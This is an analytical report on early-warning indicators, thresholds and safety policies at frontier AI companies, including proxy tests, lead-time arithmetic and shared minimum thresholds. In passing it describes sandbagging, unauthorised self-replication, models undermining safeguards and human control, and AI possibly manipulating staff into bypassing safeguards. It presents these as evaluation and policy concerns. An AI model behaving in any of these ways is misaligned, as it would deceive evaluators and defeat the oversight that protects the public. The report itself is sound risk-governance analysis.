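A proxy is weaker evidence than a direct test, but it can give a more useful warning if testers can measure it much faster. Suppose a direct test could first detect a capability 12 months before the danger arrives. If the test takes nine months to run and the safeguards take six months to build, the usable warning time is 12 − 9 − 6, or −3 months, so the safeguards are ready three months too late. A proxy might change only nine months before the danger, but if it takes half a month to measure, the usable warning time is 9 − 0.5 − 6, or 2.5 months.

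A slow test can realistically take nine months. The biology trial with 153 participants took nearly eight months from its first day to publication, not counting design and recruitment.

The proxy's advantage is fragile, as the table shows.

| Situation | Calculation (months) | Usable warning time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 12 − 9 − 6 | −3 |
| Quick proxy | 9 − 0.5 − 6 | 2.5 |
| Quick proxy, but outsiders take 2.5 months to measure it | 9 − 2.5 − 6 | 0.5 |
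| Quick proxy, but testers run it only every six months | 9 − 3 − 0.5 − 6 | −0.5 on average |
| Quick proxy, but AI progress is twice as fast | 4.5 − 0.5 − 6 | −2 |
| Quick proxy, but safeguards take two years | 9 − 0.5 − 24 | −15.5 |

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half months. With a test every six months, a change in the proxy goes undetected for three months on average. Faster progress halves the lead time because models reach the dangerous capability sooner, while safeguards may take just as long to build.

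Companies can easily underestimate how long they take to respond. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Counting until the filters covered that traffic adds 11 months to the apparent response time.

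Protection against state-backed attackers would take even longer to build. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing such protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to build it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. No test in the table gives enough warning to build this protection in time, so a company would have to start work based on a forecast.

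A leading indicator matters less when the response to harm is quick. Karnofsky's example is AI that is good at fraud. After the first incidents, banks might improve their fraud detection before losses grew very large.

Evaluators can also run some slow studies in advance. Karnofsky suggested a laboratory study in which a human expert advises novices remotely, as a future AI system might. Researchers could run it years before any model was that capable, to learn how much expert advice helps novices. Later they would only have to test whether a new model advised as well as the expert, which should take far less time than a new laboratory trial.

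### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 10 of the next 100 models will be dangerous, and an indicator flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag eight dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so only 31% of its warnings will be correct. Two of the 74 models it doesn't flag will be dangerous.

Whether this indicator is good enough depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm and the safeguards would prevent all of it. Safeguards costing $2 billion per model are then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20%. The chance is 10% before the test and 31% after a warning, so the indicator changes the decision. Safeguards costing $100 million are worthwhile if the chance is above 1%, so the developer should use them even when the indicator gives no warning, because 2.7% of those models are dangerous. If the safeguards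 cost $5 billion, a warning from this indicator alone does not justify them.

An indicator is therefore most useful for justifying moderately expensive safeguards. To justify the most expensive ones, a developer needs a more accurate test or several indicators that agree.

### Why AI research might come first

Karnofsky left some capabilities off his 2024 list of proposed thresholds because another capability could give early warning of them. For example, AI that could do research in many fields might create separate dangers in robotics, surveillance and elsewhere, but he proposed a threshold for only one field, AI research.

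Like Open Philanthropy, he expected AI to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because its experiments are quick and it requires little physical presence. He added that developers were especially likely to train their models for it. These reasons concern lead time. He also thought tests of AI research would be easier to design, which would shorten the time needed to measure the capability. Such tests could also show whether AI systems can work together to complete long projects and deal with unexpected problems, as ambitious projects in other fields would require.

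Karnofsky also argued that automated AI research could bring other dangers sooner. The leading research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. AI might then improve rapidly at hacking, weapons development or robotics research. But he thought AI research might deserve priority in testing even if this never happened.

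The two arguments imply different lead times. If AI research is simply easier for AI than robotics research, the lead time depends on how much easier, which nobody seems to have measured. If automated AI research speeds up everything else, the other dangers could follow quickly, and a warning that came only with full automation might be too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. An early-warning indicator should therefore detect partial automation.

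Karnofsky disclosed in 2024 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that he led the development of the company's new policy, which tests only AI research among the fields it names. Anthropic's choice to test only that field is therefore not independent support for his argument, which has to be judged on its reasons.

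### Does skill in AI research transfer?

Experts disagree about how much an AI system that can automate AI research could do elsewhere. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some thought it obvious that such a system would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought developers would first have to make costly efforts to collect data and adapt the system to each field.

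Part of the disagreement is about sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data. AI companies have plenty of data on AI research but much less on running a factory or growing crops. Some of OpenAI's customer-facing engineers worked with farmers in Iowa during a project with the tractor maker John Deere. If every new field needs that kind of work, skill in AI research will spread slowly to other fields.

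Experts also disagree about how far AI can avoid trial and error. In many fields, even the best researchers must see the result of one experiment before designing the next. Good simulators and automated laboratories might speed this up, but nobody knows in how many fields they will work well enough.

AI research could still be a good indicator even if transfer to other fields is slow. If robotics research follows years after AI research, the warning comes very early, and the main drawback is that companies may build some safeguards sooner than they need to. Toner and colleagues note that such a lag could give governments time to act. The indicator fails if AI transforms another field first. A specialised system for designing robots or molecules might transform its own field without being useful for AI research, and a company that tested only AI research would miss it.

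The robotics experiments give some evidence of transfer, because coding agents improved the software that controls real robots, although physical work slowed the agents down. The experiments did not compare robotics research with AI research, and nothing in them suggests that robotics research is ahead.

Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is, and how well automated data collection works. A company could also give each new model comparable tasks in AI research and robotics research, then record how many months pass before models do as well at robotics research as at AI research. This would give an estimate of the lead time, which Anthropic's policy currently lacks.

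### Biological safeguards came first

Anthropic applied stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it no longer had a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not then declared any AI research threshold crossed. When it released Opus 4.5 that November, it still expected only that future models would be close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to a company statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Anthropic determined that its current AI research threshold was met in November 2026. Waiting for that would have delayed the biological safeguards by 18 months.

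OpenAI's documents also suggest that AI research need not come first. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists tests for Critical capabilities in biology and hacking, but only for the lower "High" level in AI self-improvement. A list of tests doesn't show their results, but OpenAI may have considered its models further from the top threshold in AI research than in biology or hacking.

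These cases limit Karnofsky's argument but don't refute it. He expected AIs to become capable of AI research before other kinds of research, and he proposed separate thresholds for hacking and for helping novices make weapons. Explaining known methods to a novice takes different skills from running a research programme, so there was little reason to expect skill at AI research to give warning of that ability.

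The 18-month gap also overstates the difference. Anthropic applied the biological safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger, but it declared the AI research threshold met only when it had positive grounds for doing so. By February 2026, it was finding the AI research threshold hard to rule out. Measured to that more comparable point, the gap is about nine months.

The safeguards also do not prove that the biological danger had arrived. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite more than nine months of effort, including a well-funded randomised trial. By August, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons.

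The ability to do AI research is therefore a plausible early warning for fields where the danger comes from faster research. Developers need separate indicators for hacking and for help to novices.

### Measuring what is easy

People may choose an indicator because it is convenient, then neglect what it doesn't measure. Toner and colleagues call many useful tasks "messy" because they have vague instructions, require a lot of background knowledge or involve other people. Evaluators use far too few of these tasks, both in AI research and in other fields, because tidy tasks are easier to set and grade.

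Heavy use can also make a good measure worse. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as Goodhart's law, using MMLU, a general knowledge test. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts at around 90%. But researchers found that GPT-4 could correctly guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve scores on AI research tasks, so those scores may rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

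Companies consider more than ease of testing when they choose which capabilities to monitor. Hacking is among the easiest capabilities to test, yet Anthropic left it out of the main dangers in its August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own but thought the company should cover it anyway. AI research would deserve attention even if it were hard to measure, because automating it could affect so many other fields.

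Quick tests can also free money and staff for slow ones, but only if someone decides to reassign them. This matters more now that Anthropic has declared its AI research threshold met. If Karnofsky is right, other kinds of research may follow. Further tests of AI research can show how fast AI is improving, but they can't show whether robotics, energy or weapons research will be next. Evaluators would need tests in those fields, and such tests take time to build.

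### Precursor capabilities

Evaluators can look for the simpler skills that make up a dangerous capability, instead of using one field to warn about another. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these as skills a model needs to carry out a particular action. The underlying paper, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), gives the example of a thief, who can't take the contents of a vault without being able to get into the building and open the vault, whatever other skills they have.

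Apollo Research arranges precursor skills in zones, from basic abilities to those closest to an unacceptable risk. It wants developers to tell government institutes about each new precursor as soon as they find it, before releasing the model. The institutes would then warn one another and handle the information more securely as models get closer to that risk.

If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, its absence is strong reassurance, but its presence is much weaker evidence that the capability exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows results for tasks that an AI system might need to perform to copy itself and keep running without permission. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now long out of date, did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks. Tracking only the first skill would have given an early but rather uninformative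 warning. Evaluators learn more from the skills that models still lack, because the last of these to appear determines when the whole capability becomes possible.

Showing that a skill is necessary is hard, because a model without it may be able to hire a person or find another route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities can be effective together, and that a narrow ability can have serious consequences if the model has access to a powerful system. A list of precursors should therefore include alternative routes, and evaluators should test the skills together as well as separately.

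A milder form of a capability can also warn of an extreme one. Karnofsky proposed measuring whether AI could change people's votes or opinions at much lower cost than professional campaigners can. Researchers could test this fairly quickly and cheaply by showing volunteers different messages and comparing their reported views. A large improvement might be an early sign that AI could eventually manipulate a company's staff into bypassing its safeguards, though nobody knows whether persuasion that powerful is possible.

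### Cheap tests and general indices

Karnofsky's cheaper tests, which a model would have to pass before it could pass a limit evaluation, resemble precursors. They are easier to define, though, because they only have to be necessary for passing the limit evaluation, while a precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous act.

METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for a company policy, uses an even simpler screen. The developer sets score limits on several general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming. A model that stays below every limit doesn't need further testing for dangerous capabilities. This screen suits a small developer whose models are well behind the best, but leading models passed such limits long ago. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.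 It cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or hacking capabilities in their models.

A series of increasingly difficult tests can give warning for longer than a single test. Toner and colleagues describe four ascending levels of AI research: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. Evaluators could use the time models take to master the lower levels to estimate when they will reach the highest. However, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that evidence about them might appear only shortly before full automation.

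General capability indices are quick to calculate but don't show which danger is approaching. They are more useful for estimating how soon a company will reach a given level of capability. Suppose evaluators expect a danger when a company's index is ten points higher than today. That would take about seven months at Anthropic's earlier pace of 16.4 points a year, or about four months at its more recent pace of 29. A company can therefore use an index to decide when to run its slower tests or begin work on safeguards, provided it has some evidence for the ten-point estimate.

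The table compares these options. The ratings are rough, and the best choice will vary with the danger.

| Indicator | Link to the danger | Time to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit evaluation | Strong | Months | The result may come too late |
| Ability to do AI research | Plausible for other research, weak for help to novices | Hours for tasks, months for a full assessment | Another field may get there first |
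| Precursor capability | Strong if the skill is necessary | Usually hours or days | People or models may find another route |
| Cheap test derived from a limit evaluation | Useful while models fail | Hours or days | It saturates |
| General capabilities index | Loose | Days, once the benchmark results exist | It does not identify the danger |

### Combining indicators

Since every indicator has gaps, Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several instead of looking for a single decisive one. Toner and colleagues rate possible indicators of automated AI research by how easy they are to collect and how valuable they would be. Three scored well on both: the length of tasks a model can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of AI researchers. Tests of messy tasks and of learning on the job would also be valuable but are harder to create.

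Test scores can give an early signal because a model has an ability before people make much use of it. Data on hiring, spending and delegated work show what is happening inside a company, but they tend to change later. If automation moved fast enough, AI could take over much of the company's research before hiring patterns changed.

Combining indicators can reduce either misses or false alarms. Suppose a second indicator is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, and the two make errors independently. The table shows the average results for 100 models, ten of them dangerous.

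| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Either indicator gives a warning | 9.6 | 32.4 | 23% |
| Both indicators give a warning | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |

A developer could take easy precautions when either indicator gives a warning and reserve more burdensome ones for when both do. Errors in the two indicators are rarely independent, since giving a model poor tools can lower its scores on both. Combining a task test with company records or an uplift trial should therefore help more than combining two similar benchmarks.

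### Should a warning trigger a fixed response?

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right level for a tripwire is hard to specify in advance, people dispute what a result means when it arrives, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully predict. Sarma and colleagues think indicators are more useful for organising ongoing assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

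An indicator can also become less reliable if a positive result triggers a fixed and expensive response. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The more a positive result would cost the company interpreting it, the more likely the company is to find reasons to doubt the result and so miss a dangerous capability.

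But judgement takes time. In the earlier example, the quick proxy leaves two and a half months of usable warning, so three months of argument about what the result means would use it up. Judgement also makes it easier for a company to do nothing.

Sarma and colleagues partly address this by recommending explicit triggers for reassessment. Two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments would have to reconsider plans that assume slow progress, but they could still choose how to respond. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments should base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, but can wait for effects on jobs and wages before making many changes to employment policy, as long as they have prepared in advance.

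Companies can also agree on small steps to take before a large one. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, first announcing that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking, then gathering more evidence before concluding that it had.

In the worked example, a company could agree to start both the safeguards and the direct test as soon as the proxy gives a warning. The safeguards would be ready two and a half months before the danger arrived, but the direct test would finish half a month after the danger arrived. The company would pay for the safeguards before learning whether it needed them, and could remove them if the test found nothing.

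## Should a risk that cannot be measured well have a threshold?

Some risks have no direct test, or have one that gives no clear answer, and a company has to decide whether to set a threshold for them at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different policies on this, although OpenAI and Anthropic have differed less in practice than in their policies.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for "tracked categories". To become one, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify how advanced AI could lead to severe harm, and measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A risk is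 net new if nobody could do the same damage, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. A model at High generally needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

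OpenAI puts other worrying capabilities in "research categories". Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

| Capability | Category | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Safeguards against misuse and tighter security at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
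| Cybersecurity | Tracked | As above, plus safeguards for large-scale use inside the company at High |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Tighter security at High; the same halt at Critical |
| Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long attack without human direction) | Research | A report on safeguards against the model itself, if it is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) | Research | Better elicitation, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
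| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Move it to the tracked categories |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Show that the safeguards would still hold, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI used to test for it, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk when the company stopped. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Since OpenAI already had tests, difficulty of measurement was probably not the only obstacle. Manipulation also fits the fifth condition badly, because it tends to work slowly and people can respond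 to it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should have kept persuasion as a category.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes that threshold as exploratory and open to substantial change. OpenAI has also returned to the subject because of new laws. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU and has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said its older framework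 was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The measurability condition is also looser than it sounds. In effect, OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if tests can raise a suspicion, even if they can't confirm it. Biology meets the condition, yet Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that is unsaturated and widely validated and that covers the whole route to an attack. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold for biology, but it treated the model as High.

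### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no fixed tests for whether a model has reached them. The April 2026 version of its policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, instead calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not make a catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic publishes its judgment on each new model in that model's report.

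This kind of argument puts the burden of proof on the developer, because missing evidence counts against the model. Anthropic applied the same logic in May 2025, when it switched on stronger biological safeguards. More than nine months later, it still had neither a good case that the risk was low nor compelling evidence that it was high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

The precaution protected against misuse but did little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies. In February 2026 it admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for wider action. Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea of such policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to protect the public and late enough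 for the evidence to convince governments.

OpenAI also acted on suspicion, in a field that is easier to measure. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical hacking capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and used monitors to check the model's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour.

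By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI resolved its suspicion about hacking in weeks, while Anthropic's suspicion about biology was still unresolved after nine months. Both companies acted before they had proof. Better measurement mainly shortened the period in which OpenAI had to act without proof, and a short precaution is much easier to sustain than an indefinite one.

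### The pressure to find nothing

Anthropic later said that the precaution it took in May 2025 had come at a reasonable cost to the company. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting busy teams to work together on filters that are hard to bypass, but he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

The next level of safeguards would have been far more burdensome. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once a model crossed the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research. Karnofsky thought that in practice this meant a pause or something close to it. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would have done the public little visible good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

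Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the pressure to reach a convenient conclusion matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence supports either conclusion, a company can choose the less burdensome one and still describe its tests honestly, whereas it would have to explain away a clear result it disliked.

Anthropic's old lower threshold for AI research shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret such decisions. A model would have met the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had contained the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out. It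 published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one for AI research. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold. But the rewrite did remove a duty just as the company was becoming less confident that the duty did not apply.

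### Critics of the rewrite, and Anthropic's replies

In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It publicly grades its progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". They still became more positive after studying the changes, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

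Safety policies across the industry were vague before the rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, so outsiders could not predict what the companies would do or tell whether they had kept their commitments. The scores cover what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

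A critic replying to Karnofsky's post objected that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and had dismissed warnings that its higher security standards were unachievable. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had committed to pause, though the policy always allowed revisions.

His main reply is that rigid promises can bind a company to the wrong action and lead its staff to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He also expects Risk Reports to be more honest when a worrying conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. He concedes that the flexibility to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing. He relies on committed staff, and on outsiders comparing the reports companies publish, to guard against that.

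Events since February give this reply some support. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its remaining AI research threshold met, the kind of announcement that Karnofsky had thought the old policy discouraged. But METR had already found it plausible in the summer that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, and the company's public report had sounded more confident than its private one. The declaration also committed the company to less than it would have under the old policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's own commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. This weaker commitment may have made the company more candid, but it also means that declaring the threshold met triggers less protection.

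Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about self-grading. The February 2026 version required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer.

### Rewording a threshold that models already meet

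Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. The higher one covers models that can help stronger teams, such as moderately resourced groups with expert members, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that the wording of the higher threshold did not work. Anterola and colleagues report that the company wrote that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic thought that reading did not fit the danger it had in mind, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. It was also unsure how to judge the lower threshold, which it called too loosely specified. On 26 May, it revised the higher threshold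 "to better track the threat model of concern".

A threshold that many harmless models meet is useless as a warning, so Anthropic had a good reason to change it. But a company that wanted to avoid a costly safeguard would give the same reason. Anthropic made its reason more credible by publishing the awkward literal reading before changing the wording. It could have done more by having outside experts judge the same model under both versions, which would have shown whether the new wording was narrower in practice.

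### A common minimum for every company

If each company writes and interprets its own thresholds, a company with strict ones pays for safeguards that its competitors avoid. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds that all companies would share, though each could set stricter ones. They reached a different kind of answer for each of three risks. For AI research, they proposed a threshold of measured progress at five times the normal trend for three months.

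For hacking, they proposed a series of thresholds. A model would cross the first if it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack even once, with the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts fixed in advance. They preferred a success rate above zero to a figure such as 5% because nobody would have to defend the exact number, and because no model had completed the attack before 2026. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown weaknesses in real software and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

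The first threshold applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, a condition meant to stop one lucky run from triggering it. But one success is always enough to meet that condition. For example, one success in ten attempts gives an interval that starts at about 0.25%. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends much more on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred. A regulator would have to choose the number of attempts carefully, because it effectively sets the success rate at which a model is likely to cross the threshold.

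Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much protection a company would need after crossing the threshold. Their central estimate of the harm from public access is $68 billion a year, so the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion. Across the range of their starting estimate, the target runs from about 0.7% to 7%. They treat these figures as targets for an audit and do not claim that any existing system of restricted access meets them.

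For biology, they could specify only what evidence is missing, namely expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A simulation would combine these estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would also have to come mainly from the physical stages that now stop most people, because models already do so well on the informational ones.

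A rule based on the 90th percentile is quite cautious because it applies once a tenth of the simulated results show a doubling. Greater uncertainty makes that more likely, so a company could not avoid the threshold by declining to study the question. But the result would depend heavily on the analysis. If we replaced the simulation with the two main analyses of the large laboratory trial, and treated each interval as a spread of plausible values, the 90th percentile would be about 1.7 for the planned comparison and about 2.1 for the later one. Only the later comparison would exceed the threshold of 2, although both use the same participants. The trial also covered only part of the route to an attack.

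### Two models in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show what a shared threshold would change. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for hacking, introduced safeguards, began a programme of trusted access and published its test results. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about two weeks earlier, did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it required no action. Under the proposed minimum, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

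The comparison covers only what each company's policy required. The case shows that outsiders had no written standard for judging whether Anthropic had done enough. Mythos Preview may still have had protections, since a company can restrict a model even when its policy doesn't require it.

Hacking is one of the easiest dangerous capabilities to test, so difficulty of measurement can't explain why Anthropic's policy had no threshold for it. Until February 2026, the policy listed hacking as a capability under assessment, without a settled threshold. The rewrite removed it, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks likely to be catastrophic. Anthropic kept a threshold for biology, which it struggles to measure, so it seems to have given more weight to the size of the possible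 harm than to ease of testing.

### An earlier threshold with milder duties

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its main thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner. (Despite the name, these have little in common with OpenAI's tracked categories.) In biology, the main threshold concerns help that leads to "severe" harm, and the new one concerns help that leads to "significant but not severe" harm. At both levels, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. The main threshold also requires a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and comes with a recommended level of security for the model's weights.

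Google DeepMind's other new level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid basic oversight and work out the circumstances in which it is running. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control, so the company does not need proof that it would. The first duty is fairly light. Google DeepMind has to assess the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

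*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, calls the earlier levels good practice that other companies should consider. The reviewer criticises the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm, and for not naming the tests that would show whether a model has reached the stealth level.

Setting a threshold earlier by lowering the amount of harm that triggers it does not make a capability easier to measure. An evaluator who can't tell whether a model would help someone cause a severe biological attack will probably be just as unsure about a smaller one. An earlier threshold helps most when it depends on something simpler to observe, such as a model's first complete run through a simulated network. In biology, the threshold could be a model beating specialists on practical laboratory questions. Leading models did this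 in 2025, so that threshold would now only confirm that some duties apply to all of them.

### Three rules and who pays for their mistakes

A company that sets thresholds only for risks it can measure is most likely to err by missing a real danger. That mistake harms people who had no say in the rule. The company gains clear priorities and thresholds that are harder to dispute. It also has less reason to develop a test that would bring a new risk under the rule, although OpenAI has said it is investing in tests for its research categories.

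A company that acts on suspicion is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger. The company pays for the safeguards, which also burden legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the filters block. The public is safer as long as the safeguards work. The critic of Karnofsky's post estimated that someone could get round the protections on basically any model with about ten hours of effort, but said they had thought about the matter for only about five hours. If the safeguards are very expensive, the company also has a strong motive to dismiss its suspicion, which would put the public at risk again.

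An earlier threshold with milder duties makes each mistake less serious but doesn't rule it out. The company pays for light safeguards on many models that turn out to be harmless, and the public is exposed to any danger those safeguards don't stop. The company may also get used to the milder duties and never adopt stricter ones.

A made-up example shows when each rule does best. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $10 billion of harm. Full safeguards cost $1 billion and prevent all of the harm, while milder ones cost $100 million and prevent half. The table gives the expected total cost, which is the cost of the safeguards plus the expected remaining harm.

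| Chance that the danger is real | No safeguards | Full safeguards | Milder safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $0.15 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |

Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance is below 2%, milder safeguards are cheapest between 2% and 18%, and full safeguards are cheapest above 18%. A company with a good test could find out which range it was in. Without one, it may be unable to tell 1% from 30%. Milder safeguards are then the safest choice financially, because they cost at most $0.6 billion more than the best option, compared with $0.9 billion for full safeguards and $2 billion for doing nothing.

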